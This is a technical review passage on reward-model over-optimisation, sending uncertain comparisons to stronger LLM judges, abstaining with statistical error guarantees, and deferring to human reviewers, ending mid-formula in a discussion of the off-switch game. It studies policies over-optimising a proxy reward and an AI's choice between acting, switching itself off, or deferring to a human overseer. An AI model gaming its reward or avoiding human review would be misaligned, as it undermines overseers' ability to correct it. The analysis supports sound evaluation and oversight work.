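Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because the pooled reward model had four times as many comparisons by the end. But training only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse, so labels on the current policy's answers helped even when the total didn't grow. The gains may be larger here than in practice, because 1,000 comparisons is very little to start from, fewer than Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to clearly beat chance. Averaging the reward models from different rounds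 was not significantly better than using the latest one. With the larger proxies, averaging and the minimum rule both did nearly as well as pooling the labels.

New labels did not reliably correct a policy that was already over-optimised. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by returning to the original fine-tuned model at the start of each round, so an over-optimised policy wasted only one round of training. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold scores were no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. When they started from a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point, scores improved steadily on average, but the method failed in the runs that had over-optimised most. They conclude that early stopping remains important for any scheme that carries the policy over from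 one round to the next.

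## Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

New labels improve the reward model for the next round of training, but a system can also get a better verdict on the current comparison by sending it to a stronger judge. Large language models that reason before they judge are often more accurate than reward models, but they use much more compute per comparison. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) let a reward model decide most comparisons and send the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in their survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, would call this a cascade, because the model that uses less compute always runs first.

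### How the reward model measures its uncertainty

Xu and colleagues' reward model reads the prompt and both answers and outputs one number, g, which is positive if the first answer is better. Comparing the answers directly avoids the free constant for each prompt.

The uncertainty comes from a method called SNGP (spectral-normalised Gaussian process). The language model turns each comparison into a list of 4,096 numbers. A layer with fixed random weights converts these into features φ, which are cosines of random combinations of the numbers, and g is a trained weighted sum of the features. After training, one more pass over the data builds the matrix

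M = τI + the sum over training pairs of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φᵢφᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that the first answer in pair i is better, I is the identity matrix and τ is a small constant. The uncertainty of a new comparison is

u = √(1 + 10 · φᵀM⁻¹φ).

The value of u is close to its minimum of 1 when a comparison resembles many training pairs, and higher when the comparison is unfamiliar. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* works similarly. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch the distances between its inputs, which helps u reflect how unfamiliar a comparison is. But Xu and colleagues apply it only in the network's last block, so earlier layers could still make an unfamiliar comparison look familiar.

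The system divides g by u to get the predicted difference in reward. This shrinks uncertain differences but never changes which answer scores higher. The system uses only u to decide whether to consult DeepSeek-R1, because Xu and colleagues expect a stronger judge to help more with unfamiliar comparisons than with close ones on which raters would disagree.

The reward model was trained from Llama 3.1 8B on 6,766 human comparisons. It was right on 79.3% of held-out pairs, compared with 80.1% for the same model without the uncertainty layer.

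### Combining the two kinds of verdict

If u is at or below a threshold, the system keeps the reward model's difference. Otherwise, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two answers and labels the first as better, the second as better, or the comparison as undecided. The system converts these labels into reward differences of 2, −2 and 0. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 2 gives the first answer an 88% chance of being preferred, which is lower than the "near 1" probability that the paper describes.

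During training, the base policy writes four answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is its average reward difference from the other three. If the reward model puts the first answer 0.4 above the second, 0.3 below the third and 0.5 above the fourth, the first answer's advantage is 0.2. If the comparison with the third is sent to DeepSeek-R1, which prefers the first answer, −0.3 becomes 2 and the advantage rises to 0.97. A single routed comparison can therefore outweigh the others, and DeepSeek-R1's preference counts as 2 whether the preferred answer is slightly better or far better.

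### Accuracy for a given number of judge calls

Xu and colleagues first evaluated the router on two benchmarks of labelled pairs. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, and RM-Bench has 11,943, many of them designed so that an answer's style misleads the reward model. For comparison, they also sent randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1, using the same number of pairs as the router sent at each threshold.

| Threshold on u | RewardBench, share sent | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent | RM-Bench, share sent | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
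|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None sent | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 1.40 | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 1.35 | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 1.30 | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All sent | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 86% of the improvement available from it, compared with 36% for random pairs. On RM-Bench, the same threshold gave 69%, compared with 45% for random pairs.

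Random routing is an essential control because sending more cases to a better judge helps however they are chosen. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a cheap model checked claims and sent some to a frontier model. Sending a random 31% gave accuracy statistically indistinguishable from using the frontier model for every claim, at about a third of the cost. Sending the claims the cheap model was least confident about did better than random choice at all six budgets, but only by 0.65 to 2.51 points, mostly within the margin of error.

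Comparing by number of calls slightly overstates the advantage of Xu and colleagues' router, because DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on uncertain pairs. At a threshold of 1.30 on RM-Bench, it took 3,007 seconds on the uncertain pairs and 2,615 on the random ones. Interpolating between the random-routing results gives an accuracy of about 78.5% at 3,007 seconds, so the router's lead is about 3.4 points at equal time instead of 4.8.

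A stronger judge can also overturn a correct verdict. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), a study of routing between small and large language models, counts such cases as a gain of −1. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, DeepSeek-R1 was right on 95.5% of pairs and the reward model on 95.8%, so replacing the reward model with DeepSeek-R1 would not have improved accuracy. Routing at a threshold of 1.30 reached 98.3% because the two models made different mistakes and u helped to tell those mistakes apart.

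### Results after training

The second experiment used the router to train Llama 3.1 8B on 19,456 prompts, which gave about 117,000 comparisons. Other language models judged the trained policies on three public benchmarks. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 measure win rates against versions of GPT-4, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10. The AlpacaEval win rates below are adjusted for length.

| Training reward | Comparisons sent | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
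|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Reward model alone | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs sent | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs sent | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.63 |
| Uncertain pairs sent | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random pairs sent | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| Random pairs sent | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.41 |
| Random pairs sent | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

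Uncertainty routing beat random routing in eight of the nine matched comparisons, but the differences are small. The Arena-Hard figures have margins of error of about two points, and the best router beat the reward model alone by only 1.7 points. Two of the three policies trained with random routing did worse on Arena-Hard than the one trained without DeepSeek-R1. That is hard to explain if DeepSeek-R1 is the better judge, and it suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs. No run used DeepSeek-R1 to judge every comparison, so the most that routing could have gained in training is unknown.

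Neither experiment tested best-of-n selection. To use the router there, a developer would need a way to pick a winner from pairwise verdicts. Comparing every pair among 64 candidates takes 2,016 comparisons, and if 10% were uncertain, a single prompt would need about 200 judge calls. A knockout tournament would need only 63 comparisons and about six judge calls, but one wrong verdict could eliminate the best answer. The router also never sends DeepSeek-R1 an overrated answer whose comparisons all have a low u, and best-of-n tends to select such answers.

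### How a judge can correlate well and choose badly

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, directly studies the choice among answers to one prompt. Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with true quality over all answers to all prompts. That correlation can be high because the scores are higher for prompts that get good answers, even if they don't identify the best answer to a given prompt.

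Here is an invented example with two prompts and three answers to each.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, true quality | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Easy prompt, judge's score | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Hard prompt, true quality | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Hard prompt, judge's score | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Across all six answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.96. But the judge ranks the answers to each prompt in reverse order of quality, so best-of-3 returns the worst answer for both prompts.

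Landesberg's main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and stored reference scores stood in for true quality. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 overall, but 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. Landesberg calls this percentage recovery. If scores and quality were normally distributed within each prompt and never tied, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation, here 27%.

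Ties probably explain part of the shortfall. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs from the same prompt. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge scores them all equally, the system picks at random and gets 0.74 on average. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot break such a tie.

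Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%, although some of the test pairs were very easy. This supports Xu and colleagues' use of a pairwise model. With four candidates, however, switching from scoring each answer separately to comparing every pair lowered recovery from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts.

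### Being uncertain and having something to gain

Landesberg then tested rules for choosing which prompts to check against reference scores. The system could look up these scores for a quarter of 500 prompts and return the answer with the highest one. One rule picked the prompts with the smallest margin between the judge's two highest scores. Another picked the prompts where the judge gave the widest 95% intervals around its scores.

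| How the system picked the 25% | Average quality of returned answers | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.798 | 0% |
| Smallest margin | 0.800 | 5% |
| Widest interval | 0.808 | 26% |
| Largest actual gain | 0.836 | 100% |

The attainable gain is the improvement over picking prompts at random, and the last row requires knowing the true scores in advance. Interval width did about as well on 150 held-out prompts, where it captured 25% of the attainable gain. Consulting the reference at all still mattered more than choosing the right prompts. Landesberg's results for the full dataset imply that consulting it on a random quarter of prompts raises average quality by about 0.017, while using interval width to choose the prompts adds a further 0.010.

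A small margin is a natural sign of uncertainty, but it may mean that the answers are about equally good. The expected gain from a second opinion that is always right is

the chance that the first choice is wrong × the average loss when it is wrong.

In this invented example, the less certain choice is the one less worth checking.

| Judge's scores for the top two answers | Chance of a wrong choice | Loss if wrong | Expected gain from asking |
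|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 and 0.80 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.90 and 0.70 | 10% | 0.40 | 0.040 |

Landesberg found a weak version of this pattern in the full dataset. Choices with a larger margin were right slightly more often, but when they were wrong the loss was larger, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The 500-prompt test is not a fair trial of the margin, however, because the scores were too coarse. On 99% of the prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the margin was zero and the rule picked almost at random. Averaging five scores per answer reduced such ties to 29% of prompts, and the margin between these averages would make a better test.

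Interval width, by contrast, worked mainly by identifying the prompts where a wrong choice would lose the most. It had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether the choice was wrong, but 0.34 with the size of the loss among wrong choices. The fifth of prompts with the widest intervals had 3.6 times the expected gain of the fifth with the narrowest. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time, but only their relative widths affect the ranking. Moslem and Kelleher describe an earlier benchmark in which language models' stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness, which is consistent with the correlation of 0.08. The spread of five repeated scores predicted the gain as well as interval width did, even though prompts with a larger spread tended to have slightly fewer errors.

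The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues send a pair to the stronger judge when it is unfamiliar, not when the margin is small, and they measure accuracy on labelled pairs, where every mistake counts the same. A rule that finds likely errors scores well on that measure even if many of the errors are trivial. No one has tested whether u also picks out the pairs with the most to gain from a stronger judge.

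*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) shows that low confidence can be a good signal for choosing which comparisons to send to a stronger judge when accuracy is the goal. Subramanian used fast judges, Jev and pplx-decider, that output a probability for each option without writing any text, and sent their least confident comparisons to Claude Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer in each pair follows the instructions better, sending 17% of comparisons matched the 91.7% accuracy of using Opus for all of them. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers to hard questions, sending 60% still left accuracy about two points below Opus's 94.4%.

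### Setting the threshold or the budget

Xu and colleagues tried several fixed thresholds and reported how many judge calls each produced, but gave no rule for choosing one. A threshold of 1.35 sent about a quarter of the benchmark pairs to DeepSeek-R1 but only 6.6% of the training comparisons, so a threshold chosen on one set of prompts can send a very different share to the judge on another. They suggested adjusting the threshold during training to stay within the judge's rate limit, which was 200 requests a minute in their case.

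Landesberg fixes the budget instead and consults the reference on the highest-ranked prompts until the budget runs out. This keeps use of the reference within budget, but a live system can't rank prompts that haven't arrived yet, so it would need a cut-off taken from earlier traffic. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* notes that a single confidence ranking for several languages may also spread the budget unevenly, sending far more cases from some languages than from others, and tests an equal quota for each language as well.

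If the aim is the best average quality, the system should rank prompts by expected gain and ask the stronger judge wherever the gain justifies the call. If that judge is fallible, the expected gain must also subtract the loss from correct choices it would overturn. Estimating this gain requires past cases with scores from both judges and some measure of true quality. One approximation combined the margin with the average score of the candidates, since low averages indicate hard prompts. In Landesberg's full dataset, it captured 18% of the attainable gain at a 25% budget, without any extra calls to the first judge. RouteLMT, a translation system in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, trains its router to predict the larger model's improvement directly.

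Repeating the cheaper judgement may be a better use of the same money. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini score each of four answers eight times. The variation in its scores was only a weak sign of error, ranking a wrong verdict as more doubtful than a right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging the eight scores and adding one sentence of task-specific instructions gave 81.5% accuracy. Averaging eight scores from the full GPT-5.4 without the added instructions gave the same accuracy at about four times the cost. None of their rules for sending doubtful answers to the larger model did better at a comparable cost.

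Repeated scoring can also be limited to close comparisons. Landesberg simulated a rule that scored each answer once and rescored only the top two when their margin was below 0.10. The rule chose the best answer for 51.0% of prompts, using 7.7 calls per prompt. Scoring every answer once chose the best answer for 48.4% with 4 calls, and scoring every answer five times did so for 51.4% with 20 calls. These differences are small for a sample of 500 prompts, but a developer can try the rule before paying for a stronger judge. Limiting how often the final choice is wrong requires a threshold calibrated on labelled cases, because neither a swept threshold nor a fixed budget sets such a limit.

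## Abstaining below a threshold with an error guarantee

Even the strongest judge available will be unsure about some cases, and the system must then either return a doubtful answer or abstain. If it abstains, it answers fewer questions but makes fewer mistakes on the ones it answers. With enough labelled cases, a developer can also put a statistical limit on the error rate.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. Suppose a wrong answer costs $50, a right one costs nothing and abstaining costs $5. The expected loss from answering is $50 times the probability of error, so the system should answer only when that probability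 is at most 10%.

A 10% cut-off does not give a 10% error rate, because most of the answered cases are safer than the cut-off. Let A(t) be the share of cases with an error probability of at most t. With a cut-off of c, the number of errors per case is

∫₀ᶜ t dA(t),

and dividing by the answered share A(c) gives the error rate among the answers. If error probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 50%, the results are:

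| Cut-off | Answered share | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% |
| 20% | 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 25% |

Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimates contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The raw score of a reward model trained on comparisons is not a probability of being right, because it includes an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

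A system can answer more questions at a given error rate when its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to state their confidence in each answer. Two of the models were equally accurate on mathematics, at 73.1%. Training had pushed the first model's confidence towards 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, while the second had learned to rank its answers across questions. With errors limited to 5% of the answers given, the first could answer 0.8% of the questions and the second 42.4%. Both figures are best cases, because the thresholds were set using the test answers.

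### Confidence from simulated annotators

The harm from an error is often hard to quantify, so a developer may prefer to set a maximum error rate. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for language models that judge which of two answers is better. A verdict counts as an error if it differs from that of the majority of human raters, or of the sole rater if there is only one.

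To measure confidence, they show the judge a few examples of one rater's past choices and ask it to predict that rater's verdict on the new pair. They repeat this for N raters, usually five, and average the probabilities. The answer with the higher average wins, and that average is the judge's confidence, which is low when the simulated raters disagree.

The table compares methods for getting a confidence from GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. Calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and agreement with humans. The ranking score is the chance that a right verdict gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

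| | AlpacaEval, calibration error | AlpacaEval, ranking score | TL;DR, calibration error | TL;DR, ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability, one prompt | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Five prompts, random labels in the examples | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Five prompts, majority labels | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
| Five prompts, individual raters' labels | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

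Most of the method's improvement in calibration seems to come from adding examples and averaging over several prompts. Examples with random labels, which carry no information about any rater, gave 85% of the improvement on AlpacaEval and about 75% on TL;DR. Jung and colleagues instead credit the method's success to simulating diverse preferences.

### Testing a threshold by hand

A better confidence signal increases the answered share, but the guarantee comes from a test on a calibration set. Suppose a developer has 500 labelled cases and wants an error rate of at most 10%. At some threshold the system answers 300 of the cases and gets 20 wrong, an observed error rate of 6.7%. The true rate could be higher. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate R at which 20 or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

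Σᵢ₌₀²⁰ C(300, i) · Rⁱ · (1 − R)³⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

The solution is R ≈ 9.5%, which is below 10%, so the threshold passes. We can check this roughly by hand. At a true rate of 10%, we would expect 30 errors with a standard deviation of 5.2, so 20 errors is nearly two standard deviations below the mean.

| Threshold on confidence | Answered | Errors | Observed rate | 95% upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
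| 0.95 | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 7.1% | Passes |
| 0.90 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 9.5% | Passes |
| 0.85 | 400 | 34 | 8.5% | 11.2% | Fails |

The loosest threshold fails even though its observed error rate is below 10%. If the true rate were 10%, 34 or fewer errors in 400 cases would still occur about 18% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a true rate that high. The developer therefore uses 0.90 and answers 60% of cases instead of 80%.

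Jung and colleagues test thresholds from strictest to loosest and stop at the first failure. A developer can adopt a threshold that is too loose only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Testing many thresholds in this order therefore needs no further correction, as long as the list is fixed in advance.

Guaranteeing a low error rate requires many labels. Even with no errors, it takes 29 answered cases to establish an error rate below 10%, and 2,995 to establish one below 0.1%.

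### Escalating through three judges

*Trust or Escalate* applies this test to a series of judges. Each pair goes first to Mistral-7B, then to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4-turbo, stopping at the first judge whose confidence reaches its threshold. If none does, the system abstains. The pairs that reach a later judge are harder than average, so the method tests each judge's threshold only on the calibration cases that the earlier judges left undecided. It splits the allowed failure probability equally among the judges.

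Jung and colleagues used 500 calibration cases and a 90% confidence level, and repeated each experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. They targeted 90% agreement with humans on TL;DR and 85% on Chatbot Arena.

| | TL;DR, answered share | TL;DR, runs meeting target | Chatbot Arena, answered share | Chatbot Arena, runs meeting target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
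| GPT-4, confidence cut-off equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, observed error rate below the limit | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Without an upper limit (third row), the loosest threshold that looks acceptable on the calibration set has a true error rate close to the target, so it misses the target about half the time. The tested thresholds met the target in about 91% of runs, with a similar share of cases answered. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the verdicts.

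At the 85% target, simulating five raters cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. Simulating one rater per judge cost about two thirds as much as asking GPT-4, and the share of pairs answered fell from 63.2% to 60.9%. At an 80% target, slightly above the 77.8% that GPT-4 reached on its own, the single-rater version answered 77.6% of pairs for about a fifth of the cost.

The single-rater version agreed with humans on 85.2% of the pairs it answered, which is puzzling because it is barely above the target. An answered share of 60.9% corresponds to about 305 calibration cases, on which even one judge could make at most 37 errors (12%) and still pass, so average agreement should be near 88%. The paper does not explain the difference, so developers should check that their own implementation leaves a similar margin above the target.

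The pairs on which the system abstained were also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of raters sided with the majority on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on the pairs it judged. Some abstentions therefore reflect real disagreement among raters.

### Limiting the share of bad outputs released

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, start with a batch of finished outputs and decide which ones to release. They call an output "aligned" if it meets whatever standard the developer has chosen, such as matching a reference answer. Their method has three steps:

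1. Train a simple classifier on labelled outputs to predict whether an output meets the standard. Its prediction is the output's score.
2. For each new output, count the bad outputs in a separate calibration set that score at least as high. Add one, and divide by the size of the calibration set plus one. The result is the conformal p-value.
3. Sort the m new outputs by p-value. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, where α is the target, and release the first k outputs. This is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

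Suppose there are 99 calibration cases, five new outputs and a target of α = 10%.

| New output | Bad calibration outputs scoring at least as high | p-value | Limit, αk/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Second | 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Third | 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Fourth | 9 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Fifth | 30 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The system releases the first three. The third output's p-value of 0.05 estimates how often an output is both bad and scored at least as high as the third, so we would expect 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 such outputs among five new ones, or 8.3% of the three released. Including the fourth would raise the estimate to 0.5 bad outputs among four, or 12.5%.

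The method keeps the false discovery rate, the average share of bad outputs among those released, at or below α. This guarantee is weaker than the one in *Trust or Escalate* because it averages over calibration sets as well as batches. A developer with an unlucky calibration set could therefore exceed α in batch after batch. A batch with no releases also counts as having no errors. If nine batches in ten release nothing and the tenth releases one bad output, the false discovery rate is 10%, although every released output is bad.

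Gui and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with 500 new questions in each of 500 runs. The false discovery rate stayed within the target throughout. At a 5% target, the method released about half of the good answers from Llama-2-13B-chat, which got at most a quarter of the questions wrong. It released almost none from the weaker OPT-13B, which got about half wrong. The method needed only a few hundred labelled questions. Applying a cut-off to the model's own stated probability of being right failed to control the error rate and released fewer good answers.

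The most useful inputs to the classifier measured how similar 20 answers to the same question were, so the method needs 20 times as much generation. The guarantee also limits errors only as defined by the automatic label, which was imperfect. For example, "Kit Kat Klub" was labeled wrong as the name of the club in the film *Cabaret* because the reference answer was "KitKat".

That matters more in the second test, where a small model wrote reports on chest X-rays. Software extracted 14 possible findings from each report, and a report counted as good if at least 12 matched the radiologist's. A report that missed both findings on a scan with two could therefore still count as good, by matching on the other 12. The false discovery rate again stayed within the target, and about 500 labelled scans were enough, but the method released a smaller share of the good reports than it had of the good answers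 to trivia questions. In one example, it withheld a report that described an enlarged heart when the radiologist had found a normal one. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that the software and human reviewers can disagree, and suggest using human labels.

### When the prompts change

Both guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Suppose that, above some threshold, a system gets 5% of ordinary questions and 20% of specialist questions wrong. If specialist questions make up 10% of the answered calibration cases, the overall error rate is 6.5%. If they later make up half of the answered cases, the error rate rises to 12.5%, even though the system and the threshold haven't changed.

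Jung and colleagues calibrated the system on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others. It still met its target in more than 90% of runs, but at the 85% target, the share it answered fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. All the prompts came from the same source, so the test does not cover changes in what users ask.

A developer can label recent cases and repeat the test, or set a separate threshold for each kind of prompt. Separate thresholds protect against changes in the mix of prompts, but each needs its own calibration set. Reweighting the calibration cases to match the new mix takes less labeling, but requires an estimate of how much more or less common each kind of prompt has become. None of these methods helps with a kind of prompt that the calibration set doesn't contain.

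### Thresholds and best-of-n winners

Best-of-n sampling can break the guarantee even when the prompts stay the same. Suppose the base policy always answers correctly on 80% of prompts and always wrongly on the other 20%. A correct answer scores above the threshold 60% of the time, and a wrong one 5%. A developer sets the threshold using single answers, then starts drawing n candidates and returning the highest-scoring one if it scores above the threshold.

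| n | Answered share | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 82% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 91% | 12.3% |
| 64 | 99% | 19.4% |

With 64 candidates, a hard prompt has a 96% chance of producing at least one wrong answer that scores above the threshold, and best-of-n will return it. Many of the answers that raise the answered share are therefore wrong, so a higher share can be mistaken for an improvement. Gui and colleagues similarly note that conformal prediction sets, which contain the true answer for a stated share of cases, don't keep that guarantee on a selected subset. Their experiments always judged the first of the 20 answers, so they did not test best-of-n winners.

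The developer can fix this by calibrating on selected outputs. They run the whole system on the calibration prompts, with the same n, reward model and penalty as in use, and label only the winning outputs. If the calibration prompts come from the same source as future prompts, the winning outputs are representative of future winners, and the binomial test is valid again. In the example with n = 16, the old threshold would produce about 37 errors among 300 answered cases, more than the 10% target allows. The cascade in *Trust or Escalate* applies the same principle by testing each judge on the cases where earlier judges abstained.

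Any change to n, the base policy, the reward model or the penalty changes the winners and requires a new calibration set. Labels for ordinary answers are of little use, and labelling several candidates for one prompt does not replace labelling winners for several prompts, because errors on the same prompt are related. Choosing n on the calibration data also weakens the test. If a developer tries ten values of n at the 5% level and keeps one that passes, the chance of a false pass can be as high as 50%. Testing each value at 0.5% restores the guarantee but lowers the share of prompts answered.

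Calibration also can't make a poor score informative. If wrong winners score as high as right ones, which strong selection tends to make more likely, no threshold will meet the error guarantee and the system will have to abstain on everything. A confidence signal that was not used to choose the winner may then separate right answers from wrong ones better than the reward model's score, although it can share that score's errors.

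### Abandoning an attempt midway

The methods so far wait for a complete answer. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let a language model abandon its reasoning partway through and save the rest of the computation. After each token, a small network reads the model's internal state and estimates V, the probability that the final answer will be correct. The system stops and abstains as soon as

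V < v,

where v is the value of the fallback on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. This is Chow's rule applied at every token, with v equal to one minus the cost of abstaining. Raising v makes the system quit more often. (The paper twice states that a lower v gives higher accuracy among the answers, which contradicts its own rule.)

To train the network, Davidov and colleagues let the model finish many attempts. They label every position in an attempt 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if not. They predict only the final outcome because the model can reach a correct intermediate result and later change it to a wrong one.

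The paper proves that with exact estimates of V, the rule never does worse on average than always finishing, or than deciding from the prompt alone. But it can quit too early. Suppose quitting earns v = 0.5, finishing has an expected reward of V = 0.45, and the next step will reveal whether the approach works, moving V to 0.9 or 0 with equal probability. The rule quits at once and gets 0.5. Taking one more step and quitting only if the approach fails gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average. The rule quits too early because V is calculated as if the model always finishes once it continues, which leaves out the option of quitting later. This example violates a condition for optimality that the paper claims the rule satisfies.

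Davidov and colleagues also prove that the rule is optimal when the base policy is optimal. If answers are either right or wrong, such a policy solves every question it can possibly solve, so V is 0 or 1 from the start and monitoring the attempt has no benefit.

The experiments used Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, when the system abstained on 90% of them.

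| | Phi-3-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 16% | 43% |
| Best method deciding from the prompt alone | 34% | 69% |
| Best method deciding at a fixed token | 33% | 75% |
| Deciding at every token | 64% | 91% |

Without the rule, Phi-3-mini would get 16 out of 100 problems right. With it, the model answers only ten, about six of them correctly. On GSM8K, abstaining on 10% of questions raises its accuracy on the rest from 87% to 92%. Per 100 questions, this withholds about six wrong answers and about four right ones.

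Deciding from the prompt alone saves more computation because the model generates nothing for a rejected question. The dynamic rule achieved 63% to 86% of those savings when it abstained on 10% of questions, and 92% to 95% when it abstained on 90%. On average, it stopped in the first half of the attempt. A network trained on GSM8K also ranked attempts on OlympiadBench almost as well as one trained on OlympiadBench, but a developer cannot infer the error rate at a given threshold from a good ranking.

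Davidov and colleagues set the threshold to reach a chosen abstention rate, and on new questions the actual rate was within about 1.2 percentage points of that target on average. This controls how often the system answers but does not limit how often its answers are wrong. A developer could add such a limit with the binomial test, using an attempt's lowest V as its confidence, because an attempt survives only if V never falls below the threshold. The developer would run the system on labelled questions that the network did not train on and count the wrong answers among the surviving attempts at each threshold. They would then test the thresholds from strictest to loosest and keep the last one that passes before the first failure.

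## Deferring to human reviewers

When a system abstains, the user gets no answer, even if a human reviewer could have quickly seen that the withheld answer was good. Deferral passes the decision to that reviewer. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed why deferring can be worthwhile for a system that is unsure what people want.

### What a review is worth

In their model, a robot is considering an action but does not know its value to a human, u. The robot can act, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the human decide. Without asking, it can get at most max(E[u], 0), where E stands for an average over the robot's beliefs. A human who knows u and makes no mistakes allows the action only if u is positive, so asking is worth

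E[max(u, 0)],

which is never lower. In best-of-n sampling, the action would be returning the winning answer, and switching off would be abstaining.

Suppose an answer is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Returning it yields 0.4 on average. A perfect reviewer lets through only the good answers, which raises the average to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The gain of 0.8 is the expected harm that the review prevents.

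If a reviewer rejects good answers and approves bad ones at the same error rate e, review yields

0.6 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 2 × e = 1.2 − 2e.

A reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time still raises the average to 1.0. At a 40% error rate, review yields 0.4, no better than returning the answer unchecked. If each review carries a deduction of 0.3 on the same scale, review stops being worthwhile at a 25% error rate.

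The gain also depends on how uncertain the system is about u. If its distribution over u is normal with mean 1, a perfect review adds 0.004 when the standard deviation is 0.5, 0.08 when it is 1, and 0.40 when it is 2. This is the basic argument for sending uncertain cases to people.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For normal beliefs with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from asking is

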